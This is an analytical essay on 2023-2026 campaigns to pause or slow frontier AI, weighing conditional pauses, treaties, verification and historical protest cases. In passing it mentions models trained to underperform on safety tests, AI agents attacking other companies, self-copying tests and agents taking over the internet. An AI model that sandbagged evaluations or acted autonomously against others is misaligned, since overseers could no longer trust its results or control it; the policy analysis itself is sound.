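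They ended the strike for health reasons, without Google's agreement. Four months later, a journalist at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies joined. He replied, "I think so." Stop The AI Race, the campaign Trazzi later organised, reports that Dario Amodei said at Davos he would "figure something out" if it were only him and Hassabis. Trazzi considers the strike a success. It may well have prompted the journalist's question, but Hassabis risked little by saying so, because his rivals had no plans to stop.

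Trazzi then took the demand to San Francisco, where about 200 people marched in March 2026. Earlier American protests about AI safety had drawn about 25. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, wrote that the marchers wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to say whether they would stop developing new frontier models if every other major laboratory credibly did the same. He told Understanding AI that he wanted a request company leaders and employees could support, rather than the largest possible protest against AI. His campaign also avoided saying how a pause would work, which helped people who might have argued about the details to march together.

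Anthropic had recently removed a commitment to pause from its own safety policy. In June its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, supported part of what the marchers wanted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. The institute expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if verification systems showed that other developers at or near the frontier were doing the same.

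By the July march, Trazzi was asking chief executives for a public commitment. Another post in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* announced that 13 groups would take part and that the condition now included China as well as every other major company. Trazzi argued that a company that "expects" to pause has not committed to anything. He is right about the wording, since Anthropic could drop an expectation without breaking its word. The expectation also depends on verification systems that nobody has built.

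The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, was more generous and saw the spirit of the demand in Anthropic's statement. He joined the march because it had a definite objective that companies could conceivably meet, and would have skipped one about AI being bad in general. He also thought a pause would not leave businesses and researchers idle, since they could spend decades making sense of the models they already have. Above all, he wanted people to prove that they can still make choices about a powerful technology. If they can't, he wrote, the market is a machine god that has already taken over the planet.

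In September the campaign dropped the condition. Trazzi called on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development within the city. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, noted that the march came just after Amodei's call for a slower pace. A city is an odd authority to ask, because its authority extends at most to the companies' offices there, and the computers that train the models are mostly elsewhere.

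Some people see any conditional promise as an excuse. When more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked in July for the means to slow down together, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic answers that a company could pause alone tomorrow, but that this would mostly change who was in the lead.

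A more basic problem with the wording of the demand is that companies can meet it without any of them pausing. Suppose five companies each promise to pause if the other four pause. They keep their promises if they all stop, but also if they all carry on, because nobody's condition has been met. As in the stag hunt, both outcomes are stable. Companies could avoid this by tying the promise to signatures instead. Each would promise to stop on a certain date if the other four had signed the same promise by then, and once the fifth had signed, all five would have to stop. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* explores a conditional pledge for individual researchers, who could sign without waiting for their employers but would risk their careers.

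A condition that requires everyone is also easy to block. If six companies each had an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance of all six joining would be only 26%. If any five were enough to begin the pause, the chance of it beginning would rise to 66%, but the sixth company could then take the lead. The chances are not really independent, because each company that joins makes it easier for the next. Campaigners therefore have good reason to collect public promises one at a time, even from companies that are unlikely to have to keep them soon.

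### Pause at a danger sign

A pause could instead begin when developers or regulators find that a model is dangerous. They would test each new model, for example to see whether it could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. If a model completed, say, 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability, its developer would have to stop making more capable models until the developer could show that the danger would not arise.

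*Coordinated Pausing* extends this to the whole industry. When one company's model fails a set of tests, it pauses some of its work. Other developers are notified and pause related work too, while researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place. This removes much of the first company's reason to hide a bad result, since its rivals have to stop as well. But it also gives every company a reason to want less thorough testing across the industry.

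The alternative to a conditional pause is an indefinite pause, which would begin as soon as governments could impose it and last until it was safe to proceed. Effective altruists debated the two in 2023. They are more similar than their names suggest because both depend on a condition, which starts a conditional pause and ends an indefinite one. They differ most when nobody knows whether the next model will be dangerous, because a company may build that model under a conditional pause but not under an indefinite one.

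Supporters of a conditional pause say it would come when researchers had more powerful models to study and the public had clearer evidence of danger, so people would accept a longer halt. It would also be easier to win, because nobody would have to give up anything they are already doing. Even sceptics could agree to it. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), for example, disputes the idea that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI. Anyone who shares that view should expect the condition never to be met, and would lose little by agreeing to stop if it were.

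**Clarity** is an advantage of the indefinite pause. Campaigners may get only about five words of the public's attention, and "pause AI" fits, while a rule about test scores does not. PauseAI's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* gives a similar reason for organising around a pause, although the group would welcome any serious safety policy. Supporters of a conditional pause reply that people can misunderstand even a simple slogan, and that public pressure might push companies towards safety work that looks good but doesn't help.

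Gaming is also a bigger problem for a conditional pause than for an indefinite one. A company could choose tests that its model was likely to pass, or train the model to do badly at the specific tasks tested. In 2023, supporters of a conditional pause thought the leading companies cared enough about safety to make this unlikely in the short term. They may have been right, but Anthropic has since deleted its commitment to pause, which is simpler than gaming a test. An indefinite pause is harder to get around at the start, but companies would have a strong incentive to game any test used to end it.

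The disagreement matters most for timing. Supporters of an indefinite pause say that nobody knows where the last safe point is, and that a halt just short of superintelligence would be very fragile because a single violation could be fatal. Winning support also takes an unknown amount of time, so campaigners can't plan to succeed at the right moment. Supporters accept that a long halt could create an overhang, and one remedy they propose is to raise the limit on computing power in scheduled steps.

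Faster progress strengthens their case. The length of the tasks that models can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, according to Anthropic, compared with every seven months earlier. As an illustration, suppose AI becomes dangerous at some task length, and a test triggers a pause when models reach 1/k of that length. The warning time is then

4 × log₂(k) months

A test that triggers at half the dangerous level gives four months' warning, and one that triggers at an eighth gives a year. Two years' warning, which would be quick for a treaty, requires a trigger at 1/64. At the earlier, slower rate of growth, a trigger at an eighth would have given 21 months. The safety margin therefore has to be so wide that a well-designed conditional pause might begin now, which is what opponents of a conditional pause wanted.

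The tests also have an upper limit. METR, which measures these task lengths, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A trigger set above that limit would be unusable until someone wrote harder tasks.

After OpenAI's agents attacked other companies in July 2026, Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a pause in parts of OpenAI's frontier development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after disclosing the attack. An alarming enough danger sign can therefore make a company pause without a prior agreement. But OpenAI decided for itself whether to pause, and its rivals had no obligation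 to do the same.

### No superintelligence until it is safe

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The Pro-Human AI Declaration later included a similar demand.

Both conditions have to hold, so either scientists or the public could keep the ban in place. But the statement does not define a broad consensus or specify whose support counts. If 80% of AI researchers thought a design was safe and the rest expected it to kill everyone, supporters and opponents of lifting the ban could each claim to be following the statement. The demand for scientific consensus is also circular, because the most direct way to show that a method can control a superintelligence is to test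 it on one, which the ban forbids. Scientists would have to extrapolate from weaker systems, and the most cautious of them might never be satisfied.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, have worked out what such a ban might involve. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would be led by the United States and China. Its main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

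- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs would be free of both.

The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek used about four times as many operations to train its R1 model. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

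Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the upper limit but only two weeks to reach the lower one. The rule would therefore do a lot to prevent banned training runs, but people could still secretly carry out some runs that required approval.

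The treaty would also ban some research, a step its drafters call controversial and normally a bad idea. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. If that continued for five years, a model trained at the legal limit would be as capable as one that originally needed 243 times as much computing power. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. To avoid this, governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to keep track of the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the skills to advance frontier AI.

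The halt might last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include years of success in safety research, agreement that the field's methods work on superintelligence, and controls against misuse. Leaders could also require progress on unemployment or concentrated power first. In that case, several demands about outcomes would become conditions for restarting development.

The drafters admit that their plan has major drawbacks. It would give up useful AI, end America's technological lead and expose some secrets to inspectors. A covert project might still succeed, and governments could abuse the new powers, although the drafters think an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They also say the political will for the treaty does not yet exist, so they propose to begin with confidence-building measures.

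Part of the plan may already be out of date. The drafters wanted to stop before anyone trained a model that could substantially automate AI research, because governments would otherwise have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Humans still choose most of the research questions, but a treaty signed now would probably need the more intrusive controls that its drafters hoped to avoid.

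### No data centres until Congress legislates

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has the simplest trigger, because the halt on new data centres would begin when the bill became law. The halt would end when Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation with the protections the sponsors want. Companies could still train models in existing data centres.

Companies can now keep building while Congress is deadlocked, but the bill would make them wait until it passed a law. Technology companies that usually lobby against regulation would then need legislation to pass. Understanding AI suggested this could unite very different groups, since local opponents would get an immediate reprieve and campaigners for children, workers or AI safety would gain leverage over the legislation that followed.

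The same incentive could produce a weak law. Companies would want the quickest and mildest statute that counted as comprehensive, and Congress would decide whether it did. A later Congress could change the bill's terms or repeal it, because one Congress cannot bind the next. New York's pause on permits for large data centres instead ends by a fixed date unless officials extend it. A fixed date avoids disputes over whether a condition has been met, but the pause could end before the state finishes its new standards.

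The bill was unlikely to pass soon. Republicans controlled Congress and the White House when its sponsors introduced it, and one forecaster joked that its chances were "less than zero". Republican senator Josh Hawley said it reflected people's real concerns, but that comment was not an endorsement. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Unfinished bills expire at the end of a Congress, so unless this one passes within weeks, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

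### Conditions that nobody can check

A vague condition helps a campaign at first, because people who disagree about what "safe" means can march together for a pause until AI is safe, and a chief executive can agree to stop if others "credibly" do so. The disagreement returns when somebody has to decide whether the condition has been met. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who hoped in September 2026 that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established". Companies could agree with him and still argue for years about how high the bars should be.

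A very strict condition can make a temporary pause permanent, while a loose one can let companies carry on as before. Campaigners can reduce both risks by deciding in advance who will judge whether the condition has been met and what happens if the judge can't reach a conclusion. The second decision may matter more than the wording of the condition, because experts are likely to disagree about any system powerful enough to worry about. Delays in the judge's decision benefit the companies if development continues in the meantime, and their opponents if it stops.

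Even a precise condition is of little use if nobody can tell whether it has been met. Anthropic points out that a company can hide a training run much more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, because the chips have many other uses. A company that secretly kept training while the others paused could also take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement. But the methods and trust behind such treaties took decades to build, and Anthropic does not think the world has that long.

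Roughly, inspectors can deter a company from cheating if their chance of catching it is at least G/(G + P), where G is what the company gains by cheating undetected and P is the penalty if it is caught. If the gain is four times as large as the penalty, inspectors have to catch 80% of cheats. If the two are equal, they need to catch only half. Governments could therefore make up for imperfect inspection with heavier penalties, but it is hard to threaten a company with a penalty as large as what it would gain by building superintelligence first.

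The companies' employees have asked for help with this. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier, and Fortune (2026) reported that laboratories want neutral, government-backed checks that hold every company to the same rules. Governments could start building these tools without asking anyone to pause, and people who disagree about when a pause should begin could support the work. Until the tools exist, Anthropic can leave its offer open without having to slow down.

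## How governments and companies answer a demand to halt

Governments seldom stop a technology because a movement asks them to, but they often offer something less. These concessions have ranged from nearly worthless to almost as good as a halt. American campaigners against nuclear weapons won votes across the country but never got their freeze. European opponents of genetically modified crops got a halt of more than five years, followed by strict rules.

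### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. Its central demand, made in one sentence, was that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft meant to carry them. Arms control was then a subject for specialists, but anyone could understand a freeze. Because it applied to both countries, supporters could answer opponents who accused them of wanting America to disarm alone.

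Western Massachusetts held the first vote on a nuclear weapons freeze in November 1980. The freeze won in most of the towns that chose Ronald Reagan for president that day. More than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed it in March 1982, and on 12 June about a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. Nine of the ten states that voted on the freeze that year approved it.

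Congress was more cautious. In August 1982 the House of Representatives chose, by two votes, a milder text backed by Reagan. It passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149, but only after adding that the freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time. The resolution was not binding, and later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have ruled out. The Senate rejected the freeze by 58 to 40 in October. Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost 49 states to Reagan in the next year's presidential election.

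The campaigners got a different kind of arms control. Reagan proposed talks on cutting long-range missiles in May 1982, a month before the New York rally. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a class of shorter-range missiles, and a treaty on long-range weapons followed in 1991. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until about 1986 and then fell steeply. The treaties came later than a freeze would have, but they went further, since a freeze would have left both countries with all the weapons they had in 1982. American nuclear tests stopped in 1992, when Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium that President Clinton then extended.

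Historians disagree about how much of this the movement caused. Lawrence Wittner's *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) gives protesters in America and Europe a large share of the credit. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, told Wittner that the administration took the freeze seriously as a threat to congressional support for new weapons. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) makes the narrower claim that public pressure helped get the administration to negotiate. Reagan's admirers credit his military build-up, and many historians credit Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, when the American campaign was already shrinking.

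David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) is more sceptical about what the campaign achieved. In his account, politicians took up the word "freeze", weakened the demand and absorbed the movement's energy. The dates fit Knopf's claim best. Talks opened when the movement was near its height, but the treaties depended on a change of Soviet leader.

### Europe's halt on modified crops

Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other groups wanted to keep genetically modified (GM) crops out of Europe's fields and food, and the timing helped them. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. American GM soya began arriving in European ports that autumn. A few months later the European Commission approved a GM maize that almost every member state had declined to support.

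Supermarkets reacted before most governments did. The British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and larger rivals soon followed.

The Commission approved no new GM crops after October 1998, though the halt was never made law. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the European Union (EU) had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Approval by the member states required 62 of their 87 votes, so 26 votes could block it, and these five countries had 30. When governments were deadlocked, the Commission could still have approved crops itself, as it had with the maize, but it did not.

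The EU then wrote the rules, starting with a 2001 directive that limited each approval to ten years and made companies monitor approved crops. Two regulations in 2003 gave safety assessment to a new European food agency, required labels on food with more than 0.9% GM content, and made businesses keep records so that inspectors could trace it. The Commission ended the halt in May 2004 by approving imports of a GM sweetcorn. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel found in 2006, two years after the halt ended, that it had caused undue delay.

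Campaigners who wanted GM-free fields got most of what they asked for. Twenty years after the halt ended, EU farmers still grew only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the Commission approved in 1998. The new rules and continued opposition from governments had much the same effect on farming as the halt. But Europe's livestock still eat large amounts of imported GM soya, so some of the farming that campaigners objected to takes place in the Americas.

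Britain used its own pause to gather evidence. Seed companies agreed not to grow GM crops commercially while scientists compared them with ordinary crops on working farms. In 2003 the results showed that the way farmers managed GM beet and oilseed rape was worse for wildlife, while GM maize was better for wildlife than ordinary maize. The government approved the maize in principle, but its maker, Bayer, gave up on it because of the government's conditions.

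Scholars give the movement much of the credit, but not all of it. Rachel Schurman and William Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010) emphasises activists' pressure on supermarkets, which feared for their reputations. David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) gives more weight to the loss of public trust after food scandals. Most Europeans also gave up very little in the halt, because the first GM crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies. A halt to AI, by contrast, would delay products that many people already want.

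### Fifty-three protest groups

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson tried to look beyond famous cases by studying a sample of 53 American groups, from trade unions to a cyclists' league, that had challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. For each group, he asked whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice and whether the people it represented gained new advantages.

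| | Gained new advantages | Gained none |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accepted the group | 20 | 5 |
| Opponents did not accept it | 6 | 22 |

Of the 53 groups, 26 gained something. Those with a single demand did better than those with several, which seems to favour a movement whose only demand is a halt. But groups that wanted to displace their opponents, for example by removing them from power, nearly always failed.

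Later researchers reanalysed Gamson's data with more careful statistics. Steedly and Foley (1979) found that whether a group sought to displace its opponents mattered most. Jack Goldstone (1980) argued that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect once he accounted for displacement goals, and that groups tended to succeed during national crises. Frey, Dietz and Kalof (1992) again found that displacement goals hurt a group, as did internal splits. The advantage of a single demand is therefore much less certain than Gamson's result suggests.

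The sample of 53 groups is also small. If it were split in half and both halves had the same real chance of success, their success rates could still differ by 27 percentage points through luck alone. Gamson counted advantages whether or not the group had caused them, and his groups all predate television and social media.

His findings do little to settle the choice between slowing AI and preventing particular outcomes, since a pause and a law on children's chatbots are both single demands. The findings may be more useful for choosing which halt to demand. A permanent ban on frontier AI would end the main business of companies such as Anthropic, so it comes close to displacing them, while a six-month pause would leave them in place.

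### The six months of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked companies for a public and verifiable six-month pause, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused. No company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, correcting a claim in an earlier version of the letter, but he did not agree to a pause. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

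The letter also contained several requests that attracted much less attention. They did better than the pause.

| What the letter asked for | What followed |
|---|---|
| A six-month pause | Nothing |
| Ways to tell real content from AI-generated content | Seven companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would develop them |
| Government tracking of highly capable systems | President Biden's order of October 2023 required reports on the largest training runs |
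| Public money for safety research | Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 |
| Independent audits | A voluntary American accord in 2026, and an Illinois law whose audits start in 2028 |

The letter probably helped with some of these. In an April 2023 reply, members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act shared some of the letter's concerns and called for a summit on powerful AI. But the EU had proposed the act two years earlier, and ChatGPT's popularity would have forced governments to think about such models anyway.

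Some signatories had wanted this sort of response. The roboticist Alan Winfield told Struckman and Kupiec, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." By that standard the letter did fairly well for a while, but Donald Trump revoked Biden's order soon after taking office in January 2025, so one of the few binding results lasted about fifteen months. Peter Reiner, another signatory, believed that companies had slowed a little, but admitted that nobody could know how fast they would otherwise have gone.

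### Company leaders ask to slow down

In September 2026 the request came from within the industry, when Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with employee-like access, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments because the law makes some kinds of coordination difficult. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet.

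His rivals were surprisingly supportive. Altman and Demis Hassabis backed the call, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Altman also said he would delay taking OpenAI public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

Trump refused the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland, adding that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep that lead. He conceded that "we can put guardrails". NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also reported that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium for the same reason and wanted companies to take the lead on safety. On 14 September Trump called the warnings a hoax in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser,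 told the companies they were free to slow down without anyone's permission and suggested that they mainly feared lawsuits.

In June of that year, however, the administration had already banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about two weeks, because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export-control law, since no law on AI safety existed. The White House can therefore halt a frontier model at short notice when it sees a specific danger, even though it was unwilling to slow the whole field because of a general one.

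Opponents of AI from both parties met in Washington on 15 September for the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event that the Future of Life Institute organised to make Congress act faster. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon were both due to appear. Actors, religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also took part. According to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026), the two men agreed that unchecked AI was dangerous and that Washington was too slow to rein it in. Their agreement did not specify a remedy.

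NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reported that the House might vote that same day on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to shield households from higher energy costs caused by data centres. The bill dealt with a much smaller part of the problem and would let companies go on building.

### A one-page accord

Trump summoned the companies to the White House on 29 September, and six signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Trump called the accord "morally binding".

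On 3 December, the companies and the president's AI task force set the accord's first deadlines, which cover four of its central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor. Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

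Amodei's three steps make it fairly easy to compare the request with the response.

| What Amodei proposed in September | What the US government had done by early December |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside every frontier company | A voluntary accord under which six companies hire auditors |
| Limits on the pace of AI progress in democratic countries | No limits, though the accord mentions possible future laws |
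| Coordination with China and other authoritarian states | Steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents |

Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September, experts thought they were unlikely to agree on a slowdown (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). The hotline was much less than a slowdown agreement, but it could still be useful, since two governments that intend to coordinate later will need a way to tell each other what has gone wrong.

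The use of auditors also falls short of what Amodei requested. An evaluator with an employee's access could watch a model being trained, but the accord doesn't specify how much auditors can see, so they might see only what the company chooses to provide. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, so the difference will matter most at the other five companies.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The last two would limit how fast companies develop AI, but he still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second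 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters because a pause looks much less undesirable to someone who doubts that careful work will be enough.

### What the midterms showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and analysts disagreed about how much AI had to do with it. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' success at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

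Governments and companies can both point to evidence in Gage (2026), *The AI factions*. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but a lifelong Democrat could say that and still vote Democratic as usual. Two groups that campaigned against AI-friendly candidates targeted 11 people, and all 11 lost. That result would be remarkable in an ordinary year, but it is weaker evidence in a landslide. If each candidate had a 90% chance of losing anyway, all 11 would lose almost a third of the time, and more often if their results were correlated. The industry's spending did not achieve much, although its side was outspent by $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

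The votes on data centres are much clearer, with 40 of 41 local measures going against the industry. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, described all 40 as halts, moratoria or bans, but an example he quotes shows that some were milder. Voters in Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large developers that want tax breaks, while those in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter.

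Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data centres. If all of that expansion stalled for a year in which computing power would otherwise have grown fourfold, developers would end the year with about 2.65 times their starting capacity. Making up the difference would take about three and a half months. That would be a far longer delay than local opponents have caused so far, but Goldman was describing a possibility. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that other analysts expected more regulation but thought spending on AI would stay strong in 2027.

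Hashim thinks the result makes strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. On Hashim's early count, Democrats could have 56 senators and 261 representatives. An override takes 67 and 290, so at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives would have to join them. They might do so for a child safety law, which has Republican champions, but they seem unlikely to for a national halt, which the president has said would hand the race to China. The public may be less worried about that race, since Fortune reported that far fewer Americans rated competing with China as highly important than rated keeping AI under human control that way.

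### Do demands to halt usually produce rules?

Supporters and opponents of slowing AI development sometimes assume that a movement demanding a halt will instead get a rule about particular outcomes. Five cases allow a rough test of this assumption.

| Demand | Did the halt happen? | What else followed |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze nuclear weapons | No | Arms talks, and treaties in 1987 and 1991 |
| Stop approving GM crops in Europe | Yes, until 2004 | Labelling, tracing and stricter safety assessment |
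| Pause large AI models for six months | No | Voluntary promises and a reporting order, later revoked |
| Slow frontier AI in 2026 | No | A voluntary accord and steps towards a hotline |
| Stop data centres in particular places | Often | Conditions on developers in some places |

In three of the five cases, the authorities rejected the demand to halt and took other measures, hardly any of which were rules about outcomes. The arms treaties limited the number of weapons, which is closer to what freeze campaigners wanted. The AI accord requires companies to hire people and hold reviews, and a company could do all of this and still release a dangerous model. For AI at least, demands to halt have produced procedures more than rules about outcomes.

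The halts that happened depended on people who could block something by themselves. Five environment ministers could deny approval to a crop, and township boards can deny it to a data centre. Only the two governments building nuclear weapons had that power over them. In frontier AI, it belongs mostly to the White House and the companies, which is why the June ban took effect at once and the September request did not.

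Five well-known cases cannot show what usually happens. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 after decades of protest, and this complete halt would count against the claim. So would movements that asked for a halt and got nothing, which are easy to forget. In Gamson's sample, 22 of 53 groups gained neither acceptance nor advantages.

### Two readings of a refused halt

Supporters of deceleration can treat demanding a halt as good bargaining even when the demand is refused. Campaigners who ask for a pause and get auditors have done better than if they had asked for auditors and got a working group. The best evidence for this is the European dispute over genetically modified crops, where companies could not sell new products until the EU had written its rules, so even the industry had a reason to want them finished. The nuclear freeze campaign is weaker evidence, because Reagan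 could respond to it by offering talks without accepting its demand.

Critics can reply that they wanted the halt itself. An auditor who starts in January does little for someone who thinks the next generation of models could escape human control. A concession can also reduce the pressure for more, as Meyer thought had happened with the freeze. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as if the job were done, according to Basu.

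Which reading is right depends on how people value the rule and on whether demanding a halt makes the rule more likely. Let h be the chance of winning a halt, H its value and R the value of the rule. Let q be the chance of getting the rule after demanding a halt and being refused, and p the chance of getting it by asking for it directly. Demanding the halt is the better choice when

hH + (1 − h)qR > pR

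Suppose the halt has only a 2% chance but is worth ten times as much as the rule, and a direct request for the rule would succeed 40% of the time. Demanding the halt is then better as long as campaigners would still have more than about a 20% chance of getting the rule if the halt is refused, which is half their chance from asking directly. If the halt is worth no more than the rule, that chance has to be almost 39%, nearly as high as from asking directly.

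Nobody has measured p and q for the same rule. California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws at the request of people who mostly asked for such laws, so a demand to halt is not necessary to get them passed. The accord came 17 days after a call for a slowdown, but it also followed a summer of alarming security failures, which might have produced it without the call. For someone who thinks the accord's audits will do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, R is zero and only the 2% matters.

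## Other ways to influence AI

People who worry about AI can influence it without making public demands. They can take a job at an AI company or in government, do research that makes models safer, prepare to use the next disaster politically, or try to change who makes decisions about AI. Each of these can make a slowdown more or less likely, though none is a call to slow down or a campaign against a particular harm.

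### Working inside institutions

Campaigners distinguish between an inside game, seeking change by working within institutions, and an outside game, putting public pressure on them. In AI safety, the inside game includes working at a frontier company, testing its models with its permission and drafting policy for officials. The outside game includes protests, petitions and open letters. Before ChatGPT, people worried about AI mostly played the inside game, because the public thought of the danger as science fiction.

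Cooperative and confrontational campaigns can help each other, as they have in animal welfare. The Good Food Institute praised the meat producer Tyson Foods for investing in a company that grows meat without slaughter, while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media. A company under attack has more reason to reach an agreement with its politer critics. Similarly, AI companies would find it harder to turn away outside evaluators if a refusal made the news.

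Influencing AI companies from within requires access, which a company can withdraw. Insiders may also come to share their employer's views, especially if they depend on the salary. And many people doubt that anyone would help build a technology they thought might kill everybody, so they suspect insiders of being insincere.

In 2023 Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe accused many people in AI safety of hiding their belief that AI progress should stop, and of publicly backing something milder because they thought a halt was impossible. Leahy and Gabe call this lying because it predictably leads others to believe something false. They also think it is self-defeating, because a halt will keep sounding extreme as long as the people who want one stay quiet.

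Their main example was the "responsible scaling policy", a company's promise to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable. They said people who privately preferred a halt were publicly praising these policies, and that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position.

Readers of the post disputed the word "lying". One pointed out that a campaigner can want a $20 minimum wage and ask for $15 because that might pass, without deceiving anyone. Another doubted that most people at safety organisations wanted a halt, and worried that the accusation would make honest disagreement look like dishonesty.

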